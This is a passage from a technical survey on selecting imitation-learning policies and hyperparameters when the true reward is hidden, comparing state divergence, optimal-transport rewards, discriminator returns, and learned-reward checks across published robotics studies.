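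Straight-line distance also doesn't account for how the robot can move. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close together even though the robot must take a long path between them. Yang and colleagues address this with an embedding, learned from 10,000 random transitions, that places states according to how the robot can move between them. They used distance in this embedding to train policies from one demonstration on four simulated robots. The average score was 99.1 with the embedding and 74.4 without it, while the experts scored 88 to 117. The embedding made almost no difference on Hopper but raised the score on Ant from 40.7 to 90.5. In a maze with slightly altered starting positions, the score was 143 with the embedding and −17 without it. These results come from training policies, so they are only indirect evidence of how much the embedding would improve selection.

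### Distances between images

For policies that use cameras, the distance has to come from an image encoder. *What Matters to You?* (2023) tested several encoders by computing transport rewards, which score each video frame by its share of the matching cost. On three groups of robot manipulation tasks, the rank correlation with the true reward was between −0.17 and 0.12 for encoders used without modification, and between 0.47 and 0.61 for a representation trained on human preferences. These correlations compare moments within a video, not policies, but a distance that doesn't separate good moments from bad ones is unlikely to rank policies well. Training on preferences also requires a person to judge the behaviour, as does the method in the later *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), and imitation learning assumes that no such judgement is available.

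Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) report the best result on real robots in *ARMADA*. Their failure detector, FLOAT, embeds the images from a rollout, computes the transport cost to each demonstration and keeps the smallest. It raises an alarm when this cost exceeds a threshold, set at a high percentile of the costs of successful rollouts. They trained diffusion policies on 50 demonstrations each for pouring marbles, hanging a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. In each round, they used 30 episodes to set the threshold and 30 more to test it. Balanced accuracy averaged nearly 95%. *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance* (2026) also uses the FLOAT index to measure how far a robot has departed from expert behaviour.

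A failure detector could also rank policies by the share of rollouts it passes. If it judges successes and failures correctly with the same probability q, it passes a fraction (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p of the rollouts from a policy with success rate p. At q = 0.95, a 20-point difference in success rate between two policies becomes an 18-point difference in pass rate. At q = 0.67, the accuracy of RND in Römer and colleagues' tests, the difference shrinks to about 7 points, and detecting it takes roughly seven times as many rollouts as at q = 0.95.

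FLOAT computes its embedding with the policy's own encoder, so distances for two candidates with different encoders are on different scales. Using a single frozen encoder for all candidates would fix this, but Yu and colleagues' accuracy figures would no longer apply. Setting a separate threshold for each candidate would also work, but it requires knowing which of that candidate's rollouts succeeded. Someone with 30 labelled rollouts per candidate could compare success rates instead.

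### The order of states

Shuffling the states of a rollout doesn't change its Wasserstein distance from the demonstration. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, give the example of a demonstration that visits states 1, 1, 2. A rollout that visits 1, 2, 1 has a distance of zero, although it ends in the wrong state. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, construct a case where a path that visits the subgoals in reverse scores as well as the correct one. If success depends on the order, the reward depends on history and the matching guarantee doesn't apply.

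Ignoring the order of states probably matters less for walking robots, because their states include joint velocities, which would be wrong in a reversed gait. It matters more for assembly, or for any task where states are compared as single images. FLOAT's formula has no term for order, so the alignment in time that Yu and colleagues credit it with must come from the images, which often show how far a task has progressed.

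Several methods put the order back, mostly to train policies:

- Fu and colleagues match each frame only to demonstration frames within a few steps of it, and compare short runs of frames instead of single ones. On nine simulated manipulation tasks, average success rose to 61%, from 36% for the better of two plain transport rewards. The method assumes that the robot moves at the demonstrator's speed.
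- Dynamic time warping allows different speeds but keeps the order. Huey and colleagues show that a robot can stall at an intermediate subgoal and still score as well as one that finishes.
- ORCA, their own reward, estimates the probability that the robot has covered every demonstration frame in order. With demonstrations whose timing differed from the robot's, the average normalised return was 0.50, against 0.11 for the best method that matches single frames.
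- *MIMIC-D* (2025) compares whole trajectories when evaluating navigation policies. It computes a Wasserstein distance between sets of trajectories, using the Fréchet distance between two paths as the cost. This is the largest gap between two points that travel forward along the paths, at whatever speeds keep that gap smallest.

Keeping the order doesn't by itself solve the problem with policies A and B. ORCA multiplies the closeness to each subgoal, so B's four small errors lower its score more than A's single large one does, and ORCA still ranks A higher. The Fréchet distance is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so it selects B, the policy that succeeds. It selects B because it uses the largest gap instead of the average, but this also lets one harmless detour dominate the score.

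### Scarce and flawed demonstrations

Two samples from the same distribution are still some distance apart, and in many dimensions this distance shrinks slowly as the samples grow. With n independent samples in d > 2 dimensions, it falls roughly as n^(−1/d), so halving it for an 11-dimensional state can take about 2,000 times as many samples. Consecutive states in an episode also resemble each other, so thousands of frames from a few demonstrations contain less information than thousands of independent samples. Part of this sampling error is the same for all candidates and won't affect their order, but the rest can change the order of candidates with similar distances. The distance between one half of the demonstrations and the other gives a rough idea of how small a difference between candidates can be trusted.

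Differences in starting positions add to the noise. If a target moves between episodes, even a perfect policy tested on new targets will visit different states from those in the demonstrations. Hussenot and colleagues suggest that RND in particular may need changes for tasks with more varied starting states. Running every candidate from the same set of starting positions at least makes the comparison between them fair.

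Mistakes in the demonstrations become part of the target. Cowling's demonstrations, for instance, began with the arm idle. A policy that started moving at once would have no states to match with those frames, so it would score worse than one that copied the delay. The distance also penalises a policy for sticking to one of several good options. In the earlier obstacle example, a policy that always goes left must still be matched with the demonstrations that go right. FLOAT avoids this problem by comparing each rollout only with its nearest demonstration, but it then can't detect that the policy has learned only one of the two routes.

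### Selecting on the training objective

Because PWIL minimises a bound on a Wasserstein distance, choosing a PWIL policy by state divergence tests it on nearly the same quantity it was trained to improve. Hussenot and colleagues write that behavioural cloning with action error is the only case in their study where the selection criterion is the training objective itself. Their claim holds for PWIL only in a narrow sense. State divergence ignores actions and matches states almost optimally, while PWIL matches greedily, and the two kinds of matching can give quite different values. If the expert visits states 0 and 1 and the policy visits 0.6 and then 1.5, PWIL pairs 0.6 with 1 and leaves 1.5 for 0, for an average distance of 0.95. The best matching pairs 0.6 with 0 and 1.5 with 1, for an average of 0.55. But a policy does well on both measures by staying close to the demonstrations on average,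 so they share most of their weaknesses.

When comparing runs of one algorithm, overlap between the selection metric and the training objective is partly useful, because a run that failed to reduce its own objective probably went wrong. The overlap causes more trouble when comparing different algorithms. Hussenot and colleagues found that behavioural cloning, which minimises action error, produced the policies with the lowest action error even where they were clearly not the best policies. State divergence could favour PWIL in the same way. Adversarial methods also minimise a divergence, estimated with a discriminator, so they may benefit too, but less.

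Training can also find behaviour that scores well without completing the task. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, trained a simulated arm to put a basketball in a basket, using a transport reward computed on images. The arm learned to sweep the ball out of the camera's view and then move its empty gripper to the basket, so most frames still resembled the demonstrations. In some exploratory rollouts the arm lifted the ball, but it usually dropped it or failed to carry it to the basket, and these rollouts received less reward in the later steps. Selecting by the same transport distance would have kept the sweeping policy. Held-out demonstrations wouldn't have helped, because they would have contained the same gripper movements and been processed by the same encoder.

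A second measure with different weaknesses offers better protection. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026) trains a two-legged robot on transport rewards and reports a Sinkhorn discrepancy, along with the number of falls, forward speed and the range of motion of six leg joints. According to the paper, the discrepancy changes with episode length, because a robot that falls early leaves a different mix of early and late states, and it has to be interpreted alongside the gait measurements. Falls, speed and joint range can be measured without a reward function, but choosing them requires some knowledge of walking.

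## Can the discriminator or the learned reward choose the policy?

In adversarial imitation, the discriminator provides a reward for every step a policy takes. The imitation return is the sum of these rewards over an episode. It takes no extra computation and requires no knowledge of the task, so it is an obvious candidate for a proxy criterion. The accuracy of its policy rankings depends on the discriminator.

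### What an ideal discriminator measures

At a given state–action pair, let p be the expert's density and q the policy's. The discriminator trains by maximising the average of log D on expert data plus the average of log(1 − D) on policy data. One pair contributes

p log D + q log(1 − D).

The derivative with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), and setting it to zero gives

D = p/(p + q).

A perfect imitator has q = p everywhere, so D = 1/2. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) calls a policy optimal when the discriminator can't separate it from the expert. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), Chirra, Teoh and colleagues derive the same formula and note that the ideal discriminator's logit, log D − log(1 − D), equals log(p/q).

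AIRL uses this logit as its reward. Its average over the policy's own steps is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy's distribution to the expert's, which is 0 for a perfect imitator and negative for every other policy. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), becomes log(1 + p/q). Its average is at most log 2, which a perfect imitator reaches, because p/q averages at most 1 over the policy's steps and the logarithm is concave. So both rewards would give a perfect imitator the highest score if each candidate faced its own ideal discriminator.

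The ranking of policies below the top one is less reliable, because densities don't measure how far apart two states are. In the earlier example of a robot on a line, the expert visits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and policy B succeeds by visiting 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. B shares no state with the expert, so D = 0 and GAIL's reward is 0 at every step. A robot that stands still at 0 shares one state with the expert, where p = 1/4 and q = 1, so D = 0.2 and each step earns 0.22. The ideal discriminator therefore ranks the motionless robot above B, while the Wasserstein distance correctly ranked B higher.

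Real networks avoid some of this because they give similar outputs for nearby states. Regularisers such as the gradient penalty, which discourages steep changes in the output, strengthen the effect. A discriminator must therefore fall short of the ideal to be useful for selection. But its scores then depend on its size, regulariser and training time, which are among the settings that someone tuning the algorithm would vary.

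### Equal scores for success and failure

Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps. Under GAIL's reward, a perfect imitator scored by an ideal discriminator receives −log(1/2), or 0.693, per step, for a total of 693. A poor policy with D = 0.1 at every step receives a total of 105. (This value of D is plausible because Chirra and colleagues associate logits near −2, or D of about 0.12, with nearly random behaviour.) But the poor policy also receives 693 if the discriminator is undertrained and outputs 1/2 for everything.

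The same cases look different under other reward forms. FAIRL, another adversarial method, uses −h·eʰ, where h is the logit.

| Reward form | Perfect imitator, D = 0.5 | Poor policy, D = 0.1 | Poor policy, undertrained discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL: −log(1 − D) | 693 | 105 | 693 |
| log D | −693 | −2,303 | −693 |
| AIRL: log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | −2,197 | 0 |
| FAIRL: −h·eʰ | 0 | 244 | 0 |

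The undertrained discriminator hides the failure under every reward form. Scores from different forms can't be compared either, since a perfect imitator scoring 0 under AIRL would rank below a poor policy scoring 105 under GAIL. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) compares these two forms on the same kind of discriminator, and imitation return could not have shown which form was better.

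FAIRL even ranks the poor policy above the perfect one in this example. It gives heavy penalties where the expert goes much more often than the policy, but this policy never goes there. With D = 0.1 on all its steps, the policy misses eight-ninths of the expert's behaviour without being penalised for it.

### Why the score drifts

In actual training, each run has its own discriminator, which changes as the policy does. Orsini and colleagues started adversarial training from a policy trained by behavioural cloning. The policy usually got worse quickly at first, because the discriminator and the critic (the network that estimates future reward) were still random. An imitation return computed with such an early discriminator would also be a poor guide for choosing a policy.

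Later, a discriminator can lag behind its policy if it trains partly on stored experience from earlier, worse policies, because q in its formula then describes those policies instead of the current one. A policy whose steps are four times as common in the demonstrations as in the stored data gets D = 0.8 and a GAIL score of 1,609. No policy can average more than 693 against its own ideal discriminator, so a score well above that suggests that the discriminator is out of date.

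Discriminators can also memorise the demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues suspected that theirs sometimes did, giving expert transitions rewards that were too high. They kept only every 20th state–action pair from their 11 demonstrations, which leaves 550 expert examples if each episode has 1,000 steps. A network that recognises those examples might output 0.01 for everything else, including the steps of a perfect imitator. The perfect imitator would then score 10, less than the poor policy's 105 in the table. Comparing two runs by their learned rewards could therefore rank the worse policy higher because one discriminator overfitted.

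Some differences between expert and policy data are unrelated to skill. In Cowling's robot study, for example, the room was dimmer during the tests than during the demonstrations. A discriminator given those camera images could identify nearly every rollout by its brightness and output a value near 0, whatever the arm did, and more training would only push that value closer to 0.

One response is to monitor how stable training is. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) reports that its baseline needed careful tuning of how often it updated the adversarial function, which plays the role of a discriminator. The researchers tried intervals of 1,250, 2,500 and 5,000 steps and kept the one with "the most stable updates". This method needs no reward and can rule out runs that oscillate wildly, but a discriminator that has stopped learning is also stable. The paper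 recommends setting the interval by evaluating a trained policy on a validation set.

### Fresh discriminators and held-out demonstrations

A cleaner approach is to discard the training discriminators and train new ones for selection. One option is to train a single discriminator to separate the expert's data from the pooled rollouts of all candidates. The same discriminator then scores every candidate, but because it was trained on the pool, each candidate's score depends on which other candidates were included.

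Suppose the expert spends half its time in state A and half in state B. The four candidates are a perfect imitator, two policies that always stay in A, and one that always stays in B. The pool spends 62.5% of its time in A and 37.5% in B. The shared discriminator's logit is therefore log(0.5/0.625), or −0.22, in A and log(0.5/0.375), or 0.29, in B.

| Candidate | Average logit, shared discriminator | Average logit, its own discriminator |
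|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitator | 0.03 | 0 |
| Always in A (two candidates) | −0.22 | −0.69 |
| Always in B | 0.29 | −0.69 |

The shared discriminator selects the policy that never leaves B, because the pool visits B less often than the expert does. If only one candidate stayed in A, all the remaining candidates would tie at 0. Training a fresh discriminator for each candidate ranks the perfect imitator first. To keep the scores comparable, the discriminators should have the same architecture, amount of policy data and training schedule. Each should also be able to separate the expert from a random policy, since one that can't is undertrained.

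A discriminator trained from scratch can still memorise its training demonstrations, but held-out demonstrations can reveal this. Suppose it outputs 0.99 on its training demonstrations, and 0.1 on both held-out demonstrations and a policy's rollouts. The policy scores far below the training demonstrations, yet the discriminator can't distinguish it from expert behaviour it hasn't seen. The policy should therefore be judged by the gap between its score and that of the held-out demonstrations. Holding out demonstrations leaves fewer for training, and it doesn't correct for incidental differences between demonstrations and rollouts, such as lighting, because these affect all demonstrations alike. Correcting for them requires either removing them from the discriminator's input or recording the rollouts under matching conditions.

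### Dividing by the expert's score

In *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024) keep the training discriminator but divide the policy's score by the expert's. They call choosing checkpoints without the true reward "blind model selection". Their algorithm, TDIL, learns from one demonstration. Its discriminator estimates whether a robot can get from one state to another in a single step, rather than separating expert from policy. The positive examples are consecutive states from the policy's own experience, and the negative examples are random pairs and reversed transitions. The reward for a step is the sum of the discriminator's outputs over all expert states, so a policy gets more reward when it reaches states from which it can get to the demonstration in one step.

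The total of this reward over an episode was a poor guide. On Hopper, Ant and Walker2d it rose and then fell over three million training steps, while the true return did not. Chiang and colleagues attribute the fall to the discriminator becoming more accurate. A rough calculation makes this plausible. Even a discriminator that is right about 99% of random pairs could wrongly count 10 of 1,000 expert states as reachable, and those errors would add to the reward at every step until further training removed them.

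Their relative reward is

total reward of the policy's trajectory / total reward of the expert's trajectory,

with both totals computed by the current discriminator. If the discriminator doubles all its outputs, the ratio stays the same. An error that adds the same amount to both totals doesn't cancel. Suppose the policy can truly reach one expert state per step and the expert two, for a ratio of 0.5. Ten false counts per step raise it to 11/12, or 0.92, so an early checkpoint could look better than it is.

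Chiang and colleagues tested the relative reward on five simulated robots with five random seeds each. They measured how much true return the selected checkpoint lost, as a share of the best return in training. The rival algorithms, including CFIL, an adversarial method built on density models, used other criteria.

| Algorithm | Criterion | Average loss | Largest loss on one robot |
|---|---|---|---|
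| TDIL | Relative reward | 3% | 4% |
| CFIL | Policy loss | 13% | 50% |
| PWIL | Wasserstein distance | 25% | 45% |
| f-IRL (four robots) | Training loss | 42% | 92% |
| Behavioural cloning | Policy loss | 48% | 75% |

A loss of 3% is small, and the comparison gave the rival methods an advantage. For them, the study reports the better of the selected and final checkpoints, and picking the better one requires knowing the true return.

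However, each criterion ranked only its own algorithm's checkpoints. TDIL trained more steadily than the others, so many of its late checkpoints were probably good, and even a mediocre criterion might have lost little. A large percentage loss can also make a poor choice look more serious than it was. Behavioural cloning lost 75% on HalfCheetah, but its best checkpoint there reached only about 1% of the expert's return, so the absolute loss was tiny. The 92% loss for f-IRL on Walker2d is more serious, since its best checkpoint reached 78% of the expert's return. Applying the relative reward, the raw reward and the Wasserstein distance to the same checkpoints would separate the effect of the criterion from that of the algorithm.

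The study also tested selection within training runs, not among configurations. Chiang and colleagues chose the weight that mixes TDIL's reward with GAIL's by grid search and reported the results as true returns. This leak of the true reward probably mattered little, because any weight from 0.1 to 0.9 gave expert-level performance. Even so, the relative reward remains unproven as a way to choose hyperparameters.

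The ratio may not work with ordinary discriminators. An undertrained discriminator that outputs 1/2 everywhere gives every policy a ratio of 1 when episodes have equal length. Under AIRL's reward, a perfect imitator and the expert both score 0, so the ratio is undefined. Under log D, both totals are negative, so a worse policy gets a higher ratio. TDIL's reward avoids these problems because it is positive and doesn't vanish as the policy improves, though it can still favour longer episodes. It could also reward a policy for staying where the demonstration's states lie close together, since many of them would be reachable at once.

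### Searching for a reward formula

Chirra and colleagues had to deal with incomparable scores because they were searching for a better formula for turning the discriminator's logit into a reward. They started from the four forms in the table of reward forms above. In each of ten generations, the language model GPT-4.1-mini received pairs of formulas with their scores and wrote new ones as code. The researchers then trained policies with each new formula, using 16 random seeds, and kept the ten best formulas for the next generation. The search evaluated 200 formulas in about three hours.

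The search scored each trained policy by the Wasserstein distance between its rollouts and the expert's demonstrations. The abstract says the search was based "directly on the performance of the resulting imitation policy", which could be taken to mean the true return. Imitation return would have been useless as a score, since multiplying a formula by ten would have raised its score tenfold without improving the policy.

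The winning formula was

0.5 · sigmoid(h) · (tanh(h) + 1),

which always lies between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, a perfect imitator would earn 250 over 1,000 steps and the poor policy about 1. GAIL's reward separates them by less than a factor of seven. On SpaceInvaders, the simplified video game used for the search, the formula reduced the Wasserstein distance by 20% relative to GAIL and raised the normalised return by 12.5%. Selection by state–action divergence therefore also improved the hidden reward in this case.

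The formula transferred fairly well to other tasks. It beat four methods based on other divergences on five of seven tasks that the search hadn't used. Its advantage over GAIL was less consistent across regularisers. It had the higher average score with three of the five options, including the gradient penalty used during the search, but GAIL scored higher with no regulariser (0.85 against 0.80) and with an entropy bonus (0.73 against 0.61). So a reward formula chosen under one discriminator setup may be the wrong choice under another.

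The search also depended partly on the true reward, because the imitation policies used the same reinforcement learning settings as the expert, which had trained on it. Chirra and colleagues also let episodes vary in length on the video games because fixing the length "significantly degraded performance". With variable lengths, a reward formula that is never negative has an advantage when survival matters. However, the new formula also had a higher mean score than the others on simulated robots with fixed-length episodes.

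### When the reward is the product

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that explains the demonstrations and then trains a policy on it. Practitioners may also want the reward itself, for instance to train a robot with a different body. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* gives the example of particle accelerators, where operators have learned from decades of experience to recognize a good beam but can't easily write down what makes it good. Choosing among learned rewards is a separate problem from choosing among policies.

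The demonstrations alone can't fully settle which policy to choose. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a driving example to show that observed behaviour doesn't determine a policy's expected reward when the reward function is unknown. Suppose all the demonstrations show a car driving at 100 km/h on an empty road. One reward function always favours that speed, and another favours it unless there is a car ahead. Both explain the demonstrations equally well, so holding some out for validation wouldn't distinguish them.

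Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning narrows the choice by treating the reward as a probability model. In the form that Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use, a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ) has probability

P(τ) = exp(R(τ))/Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. A natural selection score is the average of log P, or R(τ) − log Z, on held-out demonstrations.

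The Z term is essential. Suppose there are 100 possible routes and the held-out demonstration takes one of them. Reward 1 gives every route 10 points. Reward 2 gives the demonstrated route 5 points and the others none. Reward 1 gives the demonstration more points but makes all routes equally likely, so the demonstration's log-likelihood is log(1/100), or −4.6. Under Reward 2, the demonstrated route has a probability of 148/(148 + 99), or 0.60, and a log-likelihood of −0.51. Held-out likelihood therefore selects Reward 2, which distinguishes the expert's route from the rest.

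A robot with continuous states has too many possible trajectories to list, so Z has to be estimated. If the estimation error differs between candidate rewards, it can change their ranking. A high likelihood also only shows that the reward fits behaviour like the expert's. A policy trained on that reward may find an unusual trajectory that the estimate of Z missed and that the reward wrongly scores highly.

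Baimukashev and colleagues used a related idea to choose the reward's inputs before fitting it. Their candidate features were the state coordinates, their squares and their products. They estimated the probability of each demonstration from the density of its states, dropped the normalizing constant Z, and kept the features that best predicted this probability. On CartPole, the resulting policy balanced the pole for 455 of 500 steps, compared with 115 when the reward used all the features and 93 when it used hand-picked ones. On the other two tasks, selecting features performed about the same as using all of them. A weakness of the method is that it selects features that distinguish typical demonstrations from less typical ones, and these may not be the features that make a demonstration good.

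If people can compare pairs of short episodes, another possible score is the learned reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons. The usual model gives episode A a probability of 1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))) of being preferred to B, where R is an episode's total learned reward. The reward is accurate on a comparison if it gives the preferred episode the higher total. This goes beyond the imitation setting, since it requires someone to judge behaviour. Accuracy also depends on which pairs people compare. If 80% of the pairs set a success against an obvious failure, a reward that gets all of those right and guesses on the rest is 90% accurate, even though it can't tell two decent policies apart.

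The most direct test is to freeze each candidate reward and train a new policy on it. *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model* (2020) did this for simulated robots, training a policy for 10 million steps on a reward learned from one demonstration. Retraining can reveal rewards that only worked while they kept changing alongside a particular policy. But it takes a lot of computation, since testing 25 candidates this way would need 250 million steps. Each result also depends on the reinforcement learning settings and the random seed.

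Retraining doesn't settle which policy to choose, because someone still has to judge the new policies. The 2020 paper used their true returns. Baimukashev and colleagues also compared policies, because comparing reward functions directly gives little information about whether a task gets done. They used the true return and, separately, a Wasserstein distance between the states of the policy and the expert. Only the distance would be available when the reward is hidden. A failed retraining also doesn't prove that the original policy was bad. A discriminator that outputs 1/2 on all expert-like states at the end of training may give a new policy very little to learn from, even if the policy that trained with it is excellent.

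Reward distances avoid retraining. EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, measures how far apart two reward functions are. It first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best, such as a bonus for approaching a goal that is cancelled by an equal penalty for moving away. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is

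√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for rewards that differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

EPIC can measure how good a learned reward is only by comparing it with the true reward. Researchers can therefore use it to evaluate a selection method on a benchmark, but a practitioner without the true reward can't use it for selection. EPIC can still compare two learned rewards. A large distance between rewards from different random seeds means that at least one of them is wrong. A small distance is weaker evidence that they are right, because rewards learned from the same demonstrations can share a mistake.

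Hussenot and colleagues included imitation return in their 2021 comparison of proxy criteria.

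## Which criterion came closest to the true reward when all were tested together?

State divergence came closest in the one study that compared all these criteria on the same policies. Hussenot and colleagues scored each policy by action error, state divergence, random network distillation (RND) and imitation return, then checked the true return of the policy each criterion would have selected. Most other studies test one or two criteria on the policies of a single algorithm, so it is hard to tell whether a criterion did well because it is good or because the candidate policies were easy to choose between.

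### A hundred simulated practitioners

The study tested behavioural cloning, an adversarial method similar to Discriminator-Actor-Critic, and PWIL on nine tasks. Five were the Gym walking and running robots (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid). The other four were the pen, door, hammer and relocate (moving an object to a target) tasks from the Adroit suite, which uses a simulated hand. The learners had 11 demonstrations per Gym task and 20 per Adroit task, and five more were held out. Hussenot and colleagues kept every step of each demonstration, because a practitioner would have little reason to throw data away. Many papers keep only every nth step to make the task harder for cloning.

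Hussenot and colleagues trained 100 randomly drawn configurations for each pair of algorithm and task, each under five random seeds, for 500 agents per pair and 13,500 in total. According to their appendix, the search for cloning covered the learning rate, weight decay, dropout, network size and whether to normalise observations. The adversarial search also varied the reward formula and the discriminator's learning rate, and the PWIL search varied the two coefficients in PWIL's reward. Both also varied the settings of the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm, such as its discount factor.

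Hussenot and colleagues evaluated each agent 20 times during training and computed every criterion each time. They used 50 episodes per evaluation, or ten for state divergence. They then simulated a practitioner choosing hyperparameters.

1. Draw 25 of the 100 configurations trained under one seed.
2. Take the final policy from each of the 25 runs.
3. Choose the policy with the best score on one criterion.
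4. Look up its true return.

Repeating this 20 times for each seed gave 100 simulated practitioners per criterion. In a second version, with early stopping, the practitioner could choose any of the 500 checkpoints from the 25 runs. A third version treated the algorithm as another setting, so the practitioner chose among policies from all three algorithms.

### How the criteria compared

Selecting by state divergence gave the best policies for all three algorithms, even though it used a fifth as many episodes as the other criteria based on rollouts. When it was also used to choose the algorithm, the selected policies had about the same average return as the demonstrator on both suites. Hussenot and colleagues present these comparisons in bar charts without printed values, so the margins can only be estimated. State divergence also came first in their separate test of rank correlation and ROC-AUC,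 which left out imitation return.

Action error did worse, as expected, though it still reached at least 75% of the expert's score for some combinations of algorithm and task. Its larger weakness was in choosing the algorithm, because it tended to pick behavioural cloning, which trains on the same error. Whether that preference does harm depends on the task. With configurations chosen by true return and checkpoints by state divergence, cloning reached only 0.65 of the expert's return on Humanoid, against 1.10 for the adversarial method and 1.32 for PWIL. On relocate, preferring cloning would have done no harm, since it was the best of the three at 0.73, against 0.58 for the adversarial method and 0.27 for PWIL.

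These results give little support to the earlier worry that state divergence might favour PWIL, which minimises a similar distance. State divergence matched the demonstrator on Adroit, and it would be unlikely to do so by always picking PWIL, which averaged only 0.83 on that suite even when its configuration was chosen using the true return.

RND selected well on the Gym tasks, though less well than state divergence. It was weaker on Adroit, where starting positions vary more. Imitation return was usually worse than action error, except for PWIL on Gym, where the two were about equal. For the adversarial method, much of imitation return's failure comes from the discriminator, which keeps changing during training. The search made the problem worse by mixing three reward formulas whose totals aren't on the same scale.

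PWIL has no discriminator, so its failure needs another explanation. Hussenot and colleagues suspect that its bound on the Wasserstein distance is loose on Adroit. The reward coefficients may matter as much. In the form that Hussenot gives for a door-opening task, PWIL's reward for one step is

α·exp(−βTc),

where c is the cost of matching that step to the demonstrations and T is the episode length. The search drew both α and β from 0.5, 1, 5 and 10. A perfect imitator has c = 0, so under α = 0.5 it earns 0.5 per step. A policy with Tc = 4, trained with α = 10 and β = 0.5, earns 10·exp(−2), or 1.35. If each run's imitation return used its own coefficients, the criterion would mostly have picked runs with a large α and a small β. Only one configuration in 16 has the most favourable pair, so a draw of 25 contains one or two of them, and the choice among the rest would barely count. The same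 mistake would cost less on Gym, where PWIL performs reasonably under many settings.

Scoring against held-out demonstrations instead of the training ones made little difference. For some pairs of algorithm and task, the training set worked better, perhaps because it was two to four times larger and gave a steadier estimate. Hussenot and colleagues therefore suggest using all the demonstrations for training. That advice is safest when the criterion is state divergence, which cloning does not optimise directly and the other algorithms only come close to optimising directly. The finding is more surprising when action error is used to tune cloning, because a network that memorised its training data would have a low training error however it acted in other states. The networks in the search were small and many used dropout, which probably limited memorisation.

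The study has no baseline that chooses configurations at random, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the criterion and how much from a pool with many good policies. On HalfCheetah, the adversarial method scored between 0.83 and 1.01 with settings chosen on any of the other eight tasks, so almost any criterion would have looked good. On Humanoid, settings chosen on other tasks scored between 0.06 and 0.31, compared with 1.10 for settings chosen on Humanoid itself, so a criterion that does well there is clearly able to tell good configurations from bad ones.

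### The distance from oracle selection

Oracle selection, which uses the true reward to choose both the configuration and the checkpoint, gave an average return of at least 0.9 of the expert's in 22 of the 27 combinations of algorithm and task. The exceptions were relocate for all three algorithms, and HalfCheetah and Humanoid for cloning. Selecting by a proxy instead considerably lowered the return of all three algorithms on Adroit. Hussenot and colleagues conclude that tuning on the true reward can greatly overestimate how well an algorithm would do when that reward is unavailable.

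Hussenot's thesis reports enough values to measure the part of this gap that comes from the choice of checkpoint. The columns in the table below compare ways of choosing the checkpoint, with the configuration always chosen by true return. The figures are averages over each suite's tasks.

| Algorithm and suite | Final policy | Checkpoint by state divergence | Checkpoint by true return |
|---|---|---|---|
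| Cloning, Gym | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial, Gym | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| PWIL, Gym | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Cloning, Adroit | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Adversarial, Adroit | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| PWIL, Adroit | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

State divergence improved on the final policy in every row and captured 25% to 60% of the improvement the true return would have given. The remaining gap is 0.03 to 0.07, some of which is probably luck in the 50 test episodes. Early stopping mattered most for PWIL on Adroit. Because these losses are small, most of the large Adroit gap must come from choosing the wrong configuration.

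Part of the gap comes from policies that outperform the demonstrator, rather than from poor imitation. The true return selects such policies whenever the pool contains any, but a criterion that measures resemblance to the demonstrations does not reward outperforming them. A perfect copy of the demonstrator scores 1, and on the hammer task the oracle's choices averaged between 1.27 and 1.29 for the three algorithms. Across the four Adroit tasks, returns above the demonstrator's account for at least 0.12 of the oracle's average for cloning, 0.16 for the adversarial method and 0.08 for PWIL. Using a proxy loses that amount only if the goal is the highest return rather than a faithful copy.

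An average close to the demonstrator's return also doesn't mean that the selected policies could do every task, because a score above 1 on one task can offset a low score on another. Cloning's average of 1.02 on Adroit, in the middle column, includes 1.24 on hammer and 0.73 on relocate.

### Borrowing settings from a task with a known reward

To test whether hyperparameters transfer between tasks, Hussenot and colleagues chose the configuration with the best average normalised return on a set of tasks and tried it on a new task from the same suite. The results improved steadily as they added tasks to the set. But even when they used all the other tasks in the suite, the configuration did worse than the one selected using state divergence on the target task.

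The paper also reports results for transfer between every pair of tasks, and the averages below come from these. Checkpoints were chosen by state divergence on the target task.

| Algorithm and target suite | Settings chosen on the target task's return | On another task in the suite | On a task from the other suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, Gym | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Adversarial, Gym | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
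| PWIL, Gym | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Cloning, Adroit | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial, Adroit | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| PWIL, Adroit | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Cloning lost the least when hyperparameters were transferred within a suite, which fits the explanation that supervised learning has fewer sensitive hyperparameters. On Gym, however, PWIL still scored higher than cloning with transferred hyperparameters (0.79 against 0.61), because it lost more but started from a higher level.

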